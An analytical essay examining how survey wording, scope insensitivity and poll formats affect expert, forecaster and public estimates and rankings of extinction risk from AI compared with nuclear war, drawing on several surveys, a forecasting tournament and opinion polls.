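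Different people answered each version, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey, though only about 150 people saw each version. The second version includes a cause, which may make the outcome seem more likely by completing the story, as mentioning an earthquake did for the flood in Tversky and Kahneman's study.

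The doubled median probably exaggerates the effect, since the mean rose by only about a fifth. People tend to give round numbers, and 10% is the next popular answer after 5%, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

The third version added a deadline of 100 years, which excludes every later disaster, but the median estimate stayed at 5% and the mean fell only slightly. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, which would make the answers consistent. Or they may have paid little attention to the deadline, which would be scope insensitivity.

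AI Impacts also asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. If anything, the mean should have been higher than the 16.2% for the basic question, because respondents could assume that powerful AI would arrive and "extremely bad" can cover more than extinction or disempowerment. Partition dependence doesn't explain the low mean, since it would tend to pull answers up towards an equal split of 20% per effect. Perhaps researchers gave disaster a smaller probability because they also had to assign probabilities to good outcomes.

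Wording has an even larger effect on researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first AI Impacts survey, which asked for forecasts in two ways. Some questions gave a probability, such as 50%, and asked when an event would have that chance of having happened. Others gave a number of years and asked for the probability. A person who answers "in 25 years" when asked about a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked about 25 years from now. The framing affected the answers to all of the prediction questions, and the survey team averaged the two sets of results.

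In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks and so the second milestone should come at about the same time as the first or earlier. Someone using the surveys to decide when AI might overtake nuclear war as a danger could therefore get very different answers from two nearly equivalent questions.

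Wording may also affect who takes part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven responded. If sceptics were more likely to refuse, the estimates are too high. But Dietterich is only one person, and many of the others who didn't respond probably never opened the survey.

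Other questions about AI's dangers give quite different impressions of how worried researchers are. When another survey asked AI researchers to name what worried them most about AI, only 3% gave existential risks as their answer. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because a researcher can think a disaster possible and still worry more about something that is already happening. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Researchers could hold that opinion about policy whether they put the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%, and it doesn't show whether they fear AI more than nuclear war.

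### Comparisons assembled from separate surveys

The AI researchers' 5% isn't directly comparable to the superforecasters' 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons. The first figure is almost 70 times the second, but no one judged AI to be almost 70 times as dangerous. The 5% includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline, while the 0.074% covers only extinction by 2100. The two groups also have different professions and ways of estimating small probabilities.

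The argument that a judge's general pessimism cancels out applies only when the same judges estimate both risks. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true probabilities of two disasters. If one group overstates the first by a factor *k*₁ and another group overstates the second by a factor *k*₂, the ratio of their estimates is

(*k*₁*p*₁) / (*k*₂*p*₂) = (*k*₁ / *k*₂) × (*p*₁ / *p*₂).

The first factor in the product equals 1 only if the two groups exaggerate equally. Otherwise, the result reflects differences between the groups as well as between the risks.

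The tournament's own estimates for extinction by 2100 show how much this can matter, even when the questions are identical:

| Source of the AI estimate | Source of the nuclear estimate | AI ÷ nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Superforecasters, 0.074% | 5.1 |
| Domain experts, 3% | Domain experts, 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Domain experts, 3% | Superforecasters, 0.074% | 41 |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | Domain experts, 0.55% | 0.7 |

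The last row puts nuclear weapons first, although AI comes first within each group. The second row also combines different people, AI experts and nuclear experts. Its close match with the first row is reassuring, but it could be a coincidence.

Separate surveys can still be useful if some people answer both. For example, if superforecasters answered the AI Impacts question as well as the tournament's, researchers could estimate how much of the gap came from the wording and how much from the judges. Without that overlap, a table ranking risks by published estimates only shows what different groups believe about different questions.

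### Two orders for 24 AI risks

In the 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers asked one panel of 272 specialists about the same 24 risks in two ways, which produced two rankings. The study covers only risks from AI, such as discrimination, fraud and weapons development, so it can't show how AI ranks against other catastrophes. But it is a useful test of whether a ranking depends on the question.

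The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). *Catastrophic* meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or equally grave damage to something like democracy. If *p*ⱼ is the probability that an expert gives to level *j*, the expected severity is

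*S* = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅.

Experts gave these ratings only for risks within their own expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that most concerned them. These are the risks that came in the top five on either measure (a dash marks a risk outside the top five on that measure):

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | Experts choosing it among their top three concerns |
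|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | – |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | – |
| Disinformation and influence | – | – | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | – | – | 21.6% |

The two rankings share three of their top five risks. The largest difference the study highlights is for people relying on AI too much or using it unsafely, which ranked 8th among concerns but 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that dangers outside people's own fields may stand out more to them, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

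The study can't show which explanation is right, because both the question and the judges changed. Specialists in overreliance rated its severity, but specialists in other areas also helped rank it among the concerns. Comparing the two answers only among people who rated overreliance would show how much of the difference remains when the judges stay the same.

The order could also depend on how the researchers counted concerns, because only each expert's top three received votes. A risk that every expert placed fourth would get no votes, while one that a quarter of them placed first and the rest placed last would come near the top. The experts' choices were also widely spread. The leading risk received only about twice the share it would have got if the experts had chosen three of the 24 risks at random, which is about 12.5%.

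The ranking also depends on how the categories are divided. Disinformation means using AI to influence people on a large scale, and loss of consensus reality means the breakdown of a shared understanding of facts. If the study had merged the two, the combined entry would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both. At the upper end, it would easily have ranked first.

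In the severity ranking, only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order means little. The average can also hide the worst outcomes. A risk certain to cause severe harm (level 4) has the same average as one with equal chances of causing substantial harm (level 3) or a catastrophe (level 5). This is why competitive dynamics ties for first place on average severity but comes fourth of those five for the chance of catastrophe. The levels are also uneven, since "substantial" covers 1 to 99 casualties while "severe" goes up to a million deaths. And since different specialists rated each risk, a risk could rank higher because the specialists in its field are more pessimistic.

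The order also changed when the experts imagined a different response from governments and companies. The figures above assume that nobody takes additional measures against AI risks. When experts instead assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce them, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%, while environmental harm became level with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%. Experts may reasonably think that some dangers are easier to reduce than others. But the researchers described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have been imagining quite different policies.

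Comparing the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities with the tournament's forecasts for nuclear war can be very misleading, because the two define catastrophe differently. The Delphi study's threshold is $100 billion, which a single hurricane can reach, whereas the tournament counted only events that kill over 800 million people. The tournament's nuclear experts gave a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, so a direct comparison would make AI seem more than 20 times as dangerous. When the tournament's AI experts used the stricter definition, they gave AI a 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, about a third of the nuclear experts' figure.

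## Nuclear war at different death tolls and over different periods

A disaster that kills 800 million people should usually be much less likely than one that kills 10 million, and either should be more likely within 78 years than within 8. Forecasts of nuclear war are a good test of scope insensitivity because researchers have asked similar groups for them at several death tolls and by several dates.

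### 10 million deaths and 800 million

Two years after the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a second study with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The tournament's question was almost the same, but with a toll of 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, and dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100.

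The two sets of answers cover different periods, so a fair comparison has to convert them. If the yearly probability of a disaster is always *h*, its probability over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

By this formula, the tournament superforecasters' 1.83% by 2050 comes to 0.063% a year, or 1.3% over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045. These are the medians after the same conversion for every group:

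| Group | More than 10 million deaths (asked in 2024) | More than 10% of humanity (asked in 2022, converted to 21 years) | Larger toll ÷ smaller toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Public | 10% | 4.4% | 0.44 |

If one person had given both answers, the last column would show how likely that person thought a war that kills 10 million was to go on to kill 800 million. The superforecasters' figure of 1.3 is impossible, since a probability can't exceed 1. (The problem disappears if someone mistakenly uses 0.01% for the superforecasters' 2050 forecast, but that was their estimate for extinction, not catastrophe.)

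How far the probability should fall is harder to say. One common assumption is a *power law*, under which the chance of exceeding a toll of *x* deaths is

P(more than *x*) = P(more than 10 million) × (10 million / *x*)^α.

The exponent α shows how quickly disasters become rarer as their death tolls rise. With α = 0.5, a toll 80 times as large is about one-ninth as likely, so a 1% chance of 10 million deaths implies about a 0.11% chance of 800 million. With α = 1, the same 1% chance implies 0.0125%. The superforecasters' converted estimate of 1.3% is 12 times the 0.11% figure. The experts' answers fit an exponent of only about 0.16 and the public's about 0.19.

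But nuclear war need not follow a power law. If most wars that destroy several cities escalate to a full exchange or cause a nuclear winter, the chance of 800 million deaths could be close to the chance of 10 million. To justify their ratio of 0.5, the experts would have to believe this fairly strongly. Even killing everyone in the United States and Russia would cause far fewer than 800 million deaths. The experts also spread the risk roughly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. If only the two conflicts between great powers could kill 800 million people, the ratio could not be much higher than 0.4. It could be higher if even a regional war caused a severe nuclear winter.

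An older survey also suggests that experts' estimates depend little on the death toll. In 2015, 50 national security experts estimated the chance that a nuclear conflict within 25 years would kill more people than the roughly 80 million who died in the Second World War. Williams and colleagues give the median as 5% in their text and 6.8% in a table. Even the lower figure equals the 5% that experts gave in 2024 for a toll one-eighth as large over 21 years.

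### Different people, years and information

These comparisons set one group's answers beside another's, so they don't prove that any forecaster ignored the death toll. Skilled forecasters can disagree widely about nuclear war even when they answer the same question in the same month. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who in March 2022 estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. In the 2024 study, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 0.15% to 2.3%, so a different group of 41 could easily have produced a median above 1.3%.

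The 2024 superforecasters also seem to have been less worried about nuclear weapons in general than those in the tournament. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that the use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030, which is about 0.5% a year. In 2024, the superforecasters' medians for a deliberate detonation and for a launch in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way added up to 0.6% by the start of 2030, or about 0.1% a year. If their estimate for 800 million deaths were lower than the tournament's in the same proportion, it would be about 0.3%. That is well below their 1% for 10 million deaths, so the two estimates would no longer contradict each other.

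The lower estimates could reflect different people or different news. Tournament forecasts closed in October 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and participants often mentioned that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if it faced defeat. Russia had not used one by the spring of 2024. But the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war at least fairly likely within ten years rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. This rise could explain part of the gap between the public's two answers. If so, their estimates depended on the death toll even less than the ratio of 0.44 suggests.

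Anchoring is another possibility. The tournament's materials gave participants the 2008 Oxford survey's estimate of a 10% chance of a billion deaths from nuclear war by 2100. Someone who started from 10% and adjusted downwards could have given too high a probability for 800 million deaths, even if they were generally sensitive to differences in death tolls.

### The same people at three tolls

The tournament itself offers a better test, because mostly the same people judged several tolls at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for 2030:

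| Outcome by 2030 | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 7% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.001% | 1% |

The public's estimate fell by less than half when the toll rose from 1,000 people to about 800 million. Together, their answers imply that more than half of deadly uses of a nuclear weapon would lead to the death of a tenth of humanity, and that a quarter of those disasters would kill everyone. These numbers are hard to defend with any account of how nuclear wars escalate, and a different year or different news can't explain them.

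Superforecasters did much better. Their estimate fell eightfold between 1,000 deaths and the death of a tenth of humanity, and 500-fold between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. Only 37 of them answered the question about 1,000 deaths, compared with 88 for the other two, but the pattern is clear enough. They can evidently distinguish between disasters of different sizes when they see them side by side, as the tournament's participants did. It is less clear that they would if they saw only one toll, which is how people usually encounter such questions.

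Experienced forecasters sometimes contradict themselves. In the 2024 study, participants said how various events would change their estimate of nuclear catastrophe. Some would have lowered it whether or not an event happened, which a consistent forecaster would not do. Williams and colleagues discarded such answers and any that conflicted with a participant's written reasons. The discarded answers made up fewer than 5% of the forecasts but came from 50 of the 151 participants.

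Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask about smaller or larger disasters. A clean test would be to ask one random group about 10 million deaths and another about 800 million, and then ask everyone about both. The difference between the groups would show how much the toll affects people's answers when they see only one, and their later answers would show how much a direct comparison helps.

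### Eight years, 28 years and 78 years

The formula for a constant yearly risk can also be used to test how people respond to the length of a period. The table below shows what each group's answer for 2030 would imply for 2050 and 2100 under that formula, counting 8, 28 and 78 years from 2022.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050: answer (constant risk) | By 2100: answer (constant risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
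| Public, extinction | 1% | 1% (3.5%) | 2% (9%) |
| Public, catastrophe | 4% | 6% (13%) | 10% (33%) |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% (1.7%) | 4% (4.8%) |
| Nuclear experts, catastrophe | 1% | 3.4% (3.5%) | 8% (9%) |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% (0.0035%) | 0.074% (0.01%) |
| Nuclear experts, extinction | 0.02% | 0.12% (0.07%) | 0.55% (0.19%) |

The public's answers rise far too slowly for a constant risk. Giving 1% for both 2030 and 2050 implies no risk in the 20 years between, and 2% by 2100 implies that some risk then returns. People could reasonably believe that the years to 2030 are unusually dangerous, especially with a war in Ukraine, but that wouldn't explain why the risk disappears and then returns. Rounding may partly account for this, because someone who believes the risks are 0.6% and 1.4%, and who thinks in whole percentages, will write 1% both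 times. The public would then be more sensitive to time than they appear.

For catastrophe, the forecasts of both superforecasters and nuclear experts over different periods imply a nearly constant yearly risk. This shows that they took the dates into account, but their estimate of the yearly risk could still be wrong.

If their estimates for extinction are wrong, they are wrong in the opposite direction. The yearly risk the superforecasters gave for the second half of the century is about ten times the yearly risk they gave for the period up to 2030. They didn't expect arsenals to grow nearly that much. Their median forecast was 12,700 warheads in 2024 and 13,500 in 2040. They may have expected deadlier weapons, or more wars between great powers. They may also have found it difficult to keep numbers like 0.001% and 0.074% in proportion.

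A constant yearly risk would be a poor benchmark for AI, since the systems people fear most did not exist in 2022. The superforecasters therefore had good reason to rank AI below nuclear weapons for short deadlines and above them for longer ones. The public had no such reason to give about the same probability of nuclear war regardless of the deadline.

### Birds, patients and lives

All the answers so far are probabilities. People can also be insensitive to scope in how much they *care*, even when they judge probabilities well. Economists encountered this problem when they tried to put a value on wildlife by asking people what they would pay to protect it.

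In the best-known example, from the early 1990s, researchers asked visitors to American shopping malls how much they would pay to stop migrating waterfowl from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average offer by about a tenth.

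People may have pictured a single bird covered in oil and offered money to relieve their distress at the image. More charitably, they may have seen three small percentages, because the questionnaire also described the numbers as shares of the bird population, from much less than 1% to about 2%. Even so, they offered almost the same sum for very different benefits. The nuclear studies also differ in their units, since the tournament used a percentage of humanity and the 2024 study used a number of people. Some respondents may not have realised that "10% of humans" means 80 times as many deaths as "10 million humans".

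Psychologists use the term *psychic numbing*, or psychophysical numbing, for a weakening of concern as the number of victims grows. In a review of such work, *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites an analysis of news and social media in which fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. A simple way to express numbing is to suppose that concern about *n* deaths is proportional to

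*n*^β,

where β is less than 1. With β = 0.5, for example, people care only about 9 times as much about 800 million deaths as about 10 million.

Concern can even fall as the number of victims rises. In an experiment reported in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, people read about a dentist whose unethical conduct harmed one patient or several. They thought a patient deserved less compensation when others had suffered too, and they were less supportive of punishing the dentist when there were three or ten victims than when there was one.

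Numbed feelings may not cause this. The participants' emotional reactions to the dentist didn't differ significantly with the number of patients, though the researchers asked about feelings only after people had had a chance to recommend punishment, which may have calmed them. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* also found no significant difference in distress between empathising with a group and with one person, but its participants saw neutral faces without a story, so they had little reason to feel distress. The evidence that people's decisions respond weakly to numbers is therefore better than the evidence about why.

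### Extinction and near-extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment comparing the death of nearly everyone with the death of everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned it into a survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead.

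Parfit thought that the second difference was much greater, because only extinction rules out recovery and all future generations. Most people disagreed. These are the shares who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater one:

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
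| Text asks people to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

The share was 37% among Oxford students for the basic version. It was 86% among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, though only 28 of them answered this part.

If only deaths matter, the majority are right, because the step from 0% to 80% is four times as large as the step from 80% to 100%. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences, which is why more of them chose the second step when the victims were zebras or when the text mentioned the future. The increase for sterility was not quite statistically significant in the American sample. Reminding people of the future changed many answers, but about half the British and most of the Americans were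 unpersuaded, so some of the disagreement seems to be about values.

Accepting that extinction is a larger disaster may not change what people want governments to do. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) divided 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked both how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. One group answered this question first and gave a median of 20%. The other first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which made the difference in scale obvious, and then gave a median of 9.5% for extinction.

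Humanity has about 8,000 times as many people as that city, so someone who counted only deaths would demand a probability 8,000 times smaller for extinction than for the city's destruction. The comparison did move people towards a smaller probability for extinction. But when both groups chose between preventing extinction and spending on healthcare, education and other current needs, their priorities were almost identical, averaging 0.54 and 0.64 on a scale from −3 to +3.

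In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size also left priorities unchanged, although it lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%. An intervention can therefore change how likely people think extinction is without changing how much they want to spend on preventing it.

The form of the question mattered more than the training did. People can sincerely agree that an issue should come first when they are shown no others. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be governments' very highest priority. A different sample ranked it sixth on average among eight social issues, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

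### How insensitivity changes AI's rank

Both kinds of insensitivity affect AI and nuclear war differently, because people tend to fear AI for extinction and nuclear war for the destruction of cities and countries. The tournament's public sample gave AI and nuclear weapons the same 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and gave nuclear weapons a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity. Their nuclear estimate therefore fell only fivefold between catastrophe and extinction, while the superforecasters' fell 54-fold. If the public's had fallen as much, they would have given nuclear weapons about a 0.2% chance of causing extinction and ranked AI as ten times more likely to do so.

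Correcting for the length of the period reverses the order. If the public really believed in a 1% chance of nuclear extinction by 2030, and expected the yearly risk to stay the same, they should have said 9% by 2100. Nuclear weapons would then be more than four times as dangerous as AI. The same answers can therefore put AI first, put nuclear weapons first or produce a tie, depending on which ones one trusts. The AI estimate may also be too high, since someone who gives 2% for any serious AI disaster and repeats it for extinction overstates the risk of extinction.

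Insensitivity in concern can change the order of priorities even if the probabilities are perfect. Suppose that nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing 50 million people, and AI a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion. (These numbers are invented.) Nuclear war is ten times as likely, but an AI disaster would kill 160 times as many people. If concern about *n* deaths is proportional to *n*^β, the priority of AI relative to nuclear war is

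(0.5% / 5%) × 160^β.

With β = 1, which counts every death equally, AI is 16 times as important as nuclear war. With β = 0.5 it is only about 1.3 times as important, and below about 0.45 nuclear war is more important. For people who also count the loss of future generations, the ratio at β = 1 would be higher than 16.

Mistakes about probability and differences in concern need different remedies. A forecaster who thinks a nuclear war is more likely to kill at least 800 million people than at least 10 million has made an error, and will probably correct it when shown both numbers. Someone who cares less than 160 times as much about 8 billion deaths as about 50 million may be numb to large numbers, or may hold that view after thinking about it.

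## Opinion polls that set AI beside other threats

Pollsters usually ask people to rate a list of threats, choose from the list, or name threats of their own, and seldom ask for the probability of extinction. People seem much more worried about AI in some of these tasks than in others. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, but a poll that month by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that only 4% of Americans thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction.

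### Rating each threat

YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, one at a time. Respondents said how likely each was and, unless they thought it impossible, how concerned they were about it. The table combines YouGov's figures with those in 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity* (2023), a radio station's summary of the poll.

| Cause | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
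|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| Act of God | 62% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 56% | 53% |
| Climate change | 53% | 52% |
| Asteroid | 50% | 37% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| Inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranks seventh by likelihood and fifth by concern, and the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.86. AI is the only threat that more people were concerned about than thought likely, which fits the earlier evidence that worry reflects dread as well as probability. Concern about extinction doesn't imply much everyday worry. When Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% said only a little or not at all.

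The likelihood question had no time limit, which may explain why asteroids ranked above AI. Another very large impact is close to certain over hundreds of millions of years, but much less likely this century. Shorter time limits also lower the figures for AI. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50.

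Respondents who rate threats separately don't have to compare them. Each threat's total is the number of people who rated it above some threshold. Someone who calls both nuclear war and AI "very likely" adds one to each total without revealing which they think is more likely. One in ten of YouGov's respondents were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes.

Mentioning a specific cause also seems to raise concern. Before any causes came up in the poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned that AI would cause it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the error that Tversky and Kahneman found with the flood and the earthquake. In a later YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, far fewer than the 66% who had been concerned about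 nuclear weapons, which are a technology. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, and people asked about "a technology" may not have thought of nuclear weapons.

The 2023 result was reliable in one respect, because it didn't change when the questions before it did. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about their concern over AI, straight after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that those questions had frightened people. The second poll moved or dropped them, and 46% of people were again concerned.

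The gap between concern about AI and concern about nuclear weapons was smaller among people who used AI tools more often. Among people who never used them, 37% were concerned about AI and 69% about nuclear weapons. Among those who used them somewhat or very often, the figures were 63% and 70%. Using AI may make people more wary of it, or frequent users may be younger, and adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about AI.

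### Choosing from a list

Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans to pick the single most likely cause of extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. Asteroids came next, then pandemics with 8% and AI with 4%, last of the five named threats. A question like this counts only first choices, so it can badly misrepresent a threat that many people put second. Suppose that 100 people rank four threats like this:

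| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Nuclear war | AI | Climate change | Pandemic |
| 35 | Climate change | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic |
| 21 | Pandemic | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
| 4 | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Pandemic |

If a pollster asks for the most likely cause, AI comes last with 4%. If the pollster asks for the two most likely causes, all 100 people include AI and only 44 include nuclear war. AI also beats each of the other threats when the two are compared directly, with 60 of the 100 people thinking it more likely than nuclear war, 65 more likely than climate change and 79 more likely than a pandemic.

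Polls that allow more than one answer can check whether real opinion looks like this. YouGov asks people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that 55% chose nuclear war, 38% climate change, 29% a pandemic and 17% AI. If AI were nearly everyone's second worry, nearly everyone would have chosen it. Most respondents seem to have picked only two causes, so some people who left AI out could have ranked it third, but few of them can have ranked it second. AI's 4% share of first choices probably understates how many people take AI seriously, but not by enough to hide a majority.

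### Naming threats without a list

A list of threats can suggest answers that respondents wouldn't have thought of themselves. To avoid this, Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. Climate change was named by 58% of respondents, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). Only 9% named AI, about the same as natural disasters. In earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI without a prompt.

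AI's 9% is about half its share in YouGov's British poll a year earlier, even though climate change's share was much larger than in that poll. Rethink Priorities thinks climate change gained because nearly all of Rethink's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's gave about two. If AI had gained in the same proportion, about 26% would have named it. The calculation is crude, since the polls also differed in date and deadline, but it suggests that many people consider AI a plausible cause of extinction only when they see it on a list. Or they may think of it without a list but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

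The categories also affected which threat came first. Many people wrote "war" without mentioning nuclear weapons, and the researchers counted those answers separately. After they merged the two categories, 75% had named war or weapons of mass destruction, ahead of the 65% who had named climate change or another environmental problem. This resembles partition dependence, except that the researchers divided the answers into categories after people had given them.

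The four tasks give these results for nuclear war and AI:

| Task | Poll | Nuclear war | AI | Nuclear war ÷ AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each threat | YouGov, United States, 2023 | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| Choose up to three | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 55% | 17% | 3.2 |
| Name three without a list | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |
| Choose one | Rethink Priorities, United States, 2023 | 42% | 4% | 10.5 |

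Nuclear war ranks above AI in every task, so their order does not depend on the format. However, the ratio between them changes more than sixfold. Because the ratios compare numbers of people rather than probabilities, none of them shows how many times likelier people think nuclear war is.

### The same question, repeated

Polls that repeat a question word for word are the best evidence on whether the order is stable. YouGov's British question about up to three causes goes back to 2016. The table brings together YouGov's 2016 poll, YouGov (2022) and the polls that followed (a dash marks a missing figure):

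| Cause | 2016 | January 2022 | February 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | – | 29% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 26% | – | – | 20% |
| AI or robots | 5% | – | 7% | 17% |

In January 2022 nearly equal shares chose nuclear war and climate change. After Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, YouGov found that nuclear war had gained 18 points while the other causes had hardly moved. COVID-19 had much less effect. The share choosing a pandemic rose only from 27% to 30% between 2016 and 2022, which YouGov notes is within the margin of error. People may have concluded from COVID-19 that a pandemic can kill millions without threatening the species, whereas the war in Ukraine reminded them of nuclear war, whose full effects nobody has yet seen. Support for government contingency plans against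 pandemics did rise, by 11 points to 84%.

AI was the only cause whose share rose between February 2022 and mid-2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement. It gained 10 points but still ranked behind four other threats in the table. The share of people who expected an extinction event in their lifetime did not rise, so AI seems to have become more prominent among people's fears without making them more afraid of extinction overall.

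In 2025 YouGov put the same question to Americans twice, about six weeks apart, with the same eleven named causes. These are the leading results from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025):

| Cause | August, all | August, Democrats | August, Republicans | September, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% | 35% |
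| Pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% | 26% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 16% | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| Volcano or tsunami | 15% | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Religious apocalypse | 12% | 5% | 19% | 14% |
| Bees dying out | 11% | 11% | 13% | 7% |

The top four came in the same order both times, matching the order in Britain in 2023, while AI fell from fifth place to seventh. The rank correlation between the two full lists is 0.96, though zombies and aliens, which almost nobody chose, help keep it high. AI's four-point fall is close to the most that chance would usually produce, and bees also fell by four points. The published questionnaires show that the context changed too, with the question coming before a series of questions about AI in August and after ten about God, the Bible and the end of the world in September. AI's exact place in the lower half of the list therefore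 means little, but its distance from nuclear war is far too large for chance or context to explain.

The order varied much more between political parties. Republicans chose AI more often than climate change (18% against 12%), while Democrats chose climate change more than four times as often as AI. Part of the difference over AI may come from the limit of three choices, because a Democrat who uses one on climate change has fewer left for other threats. Rethink Priorities suspects something similar in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI and unlikely to name climate change. Asking people to rate every threat separately would remove this limit.

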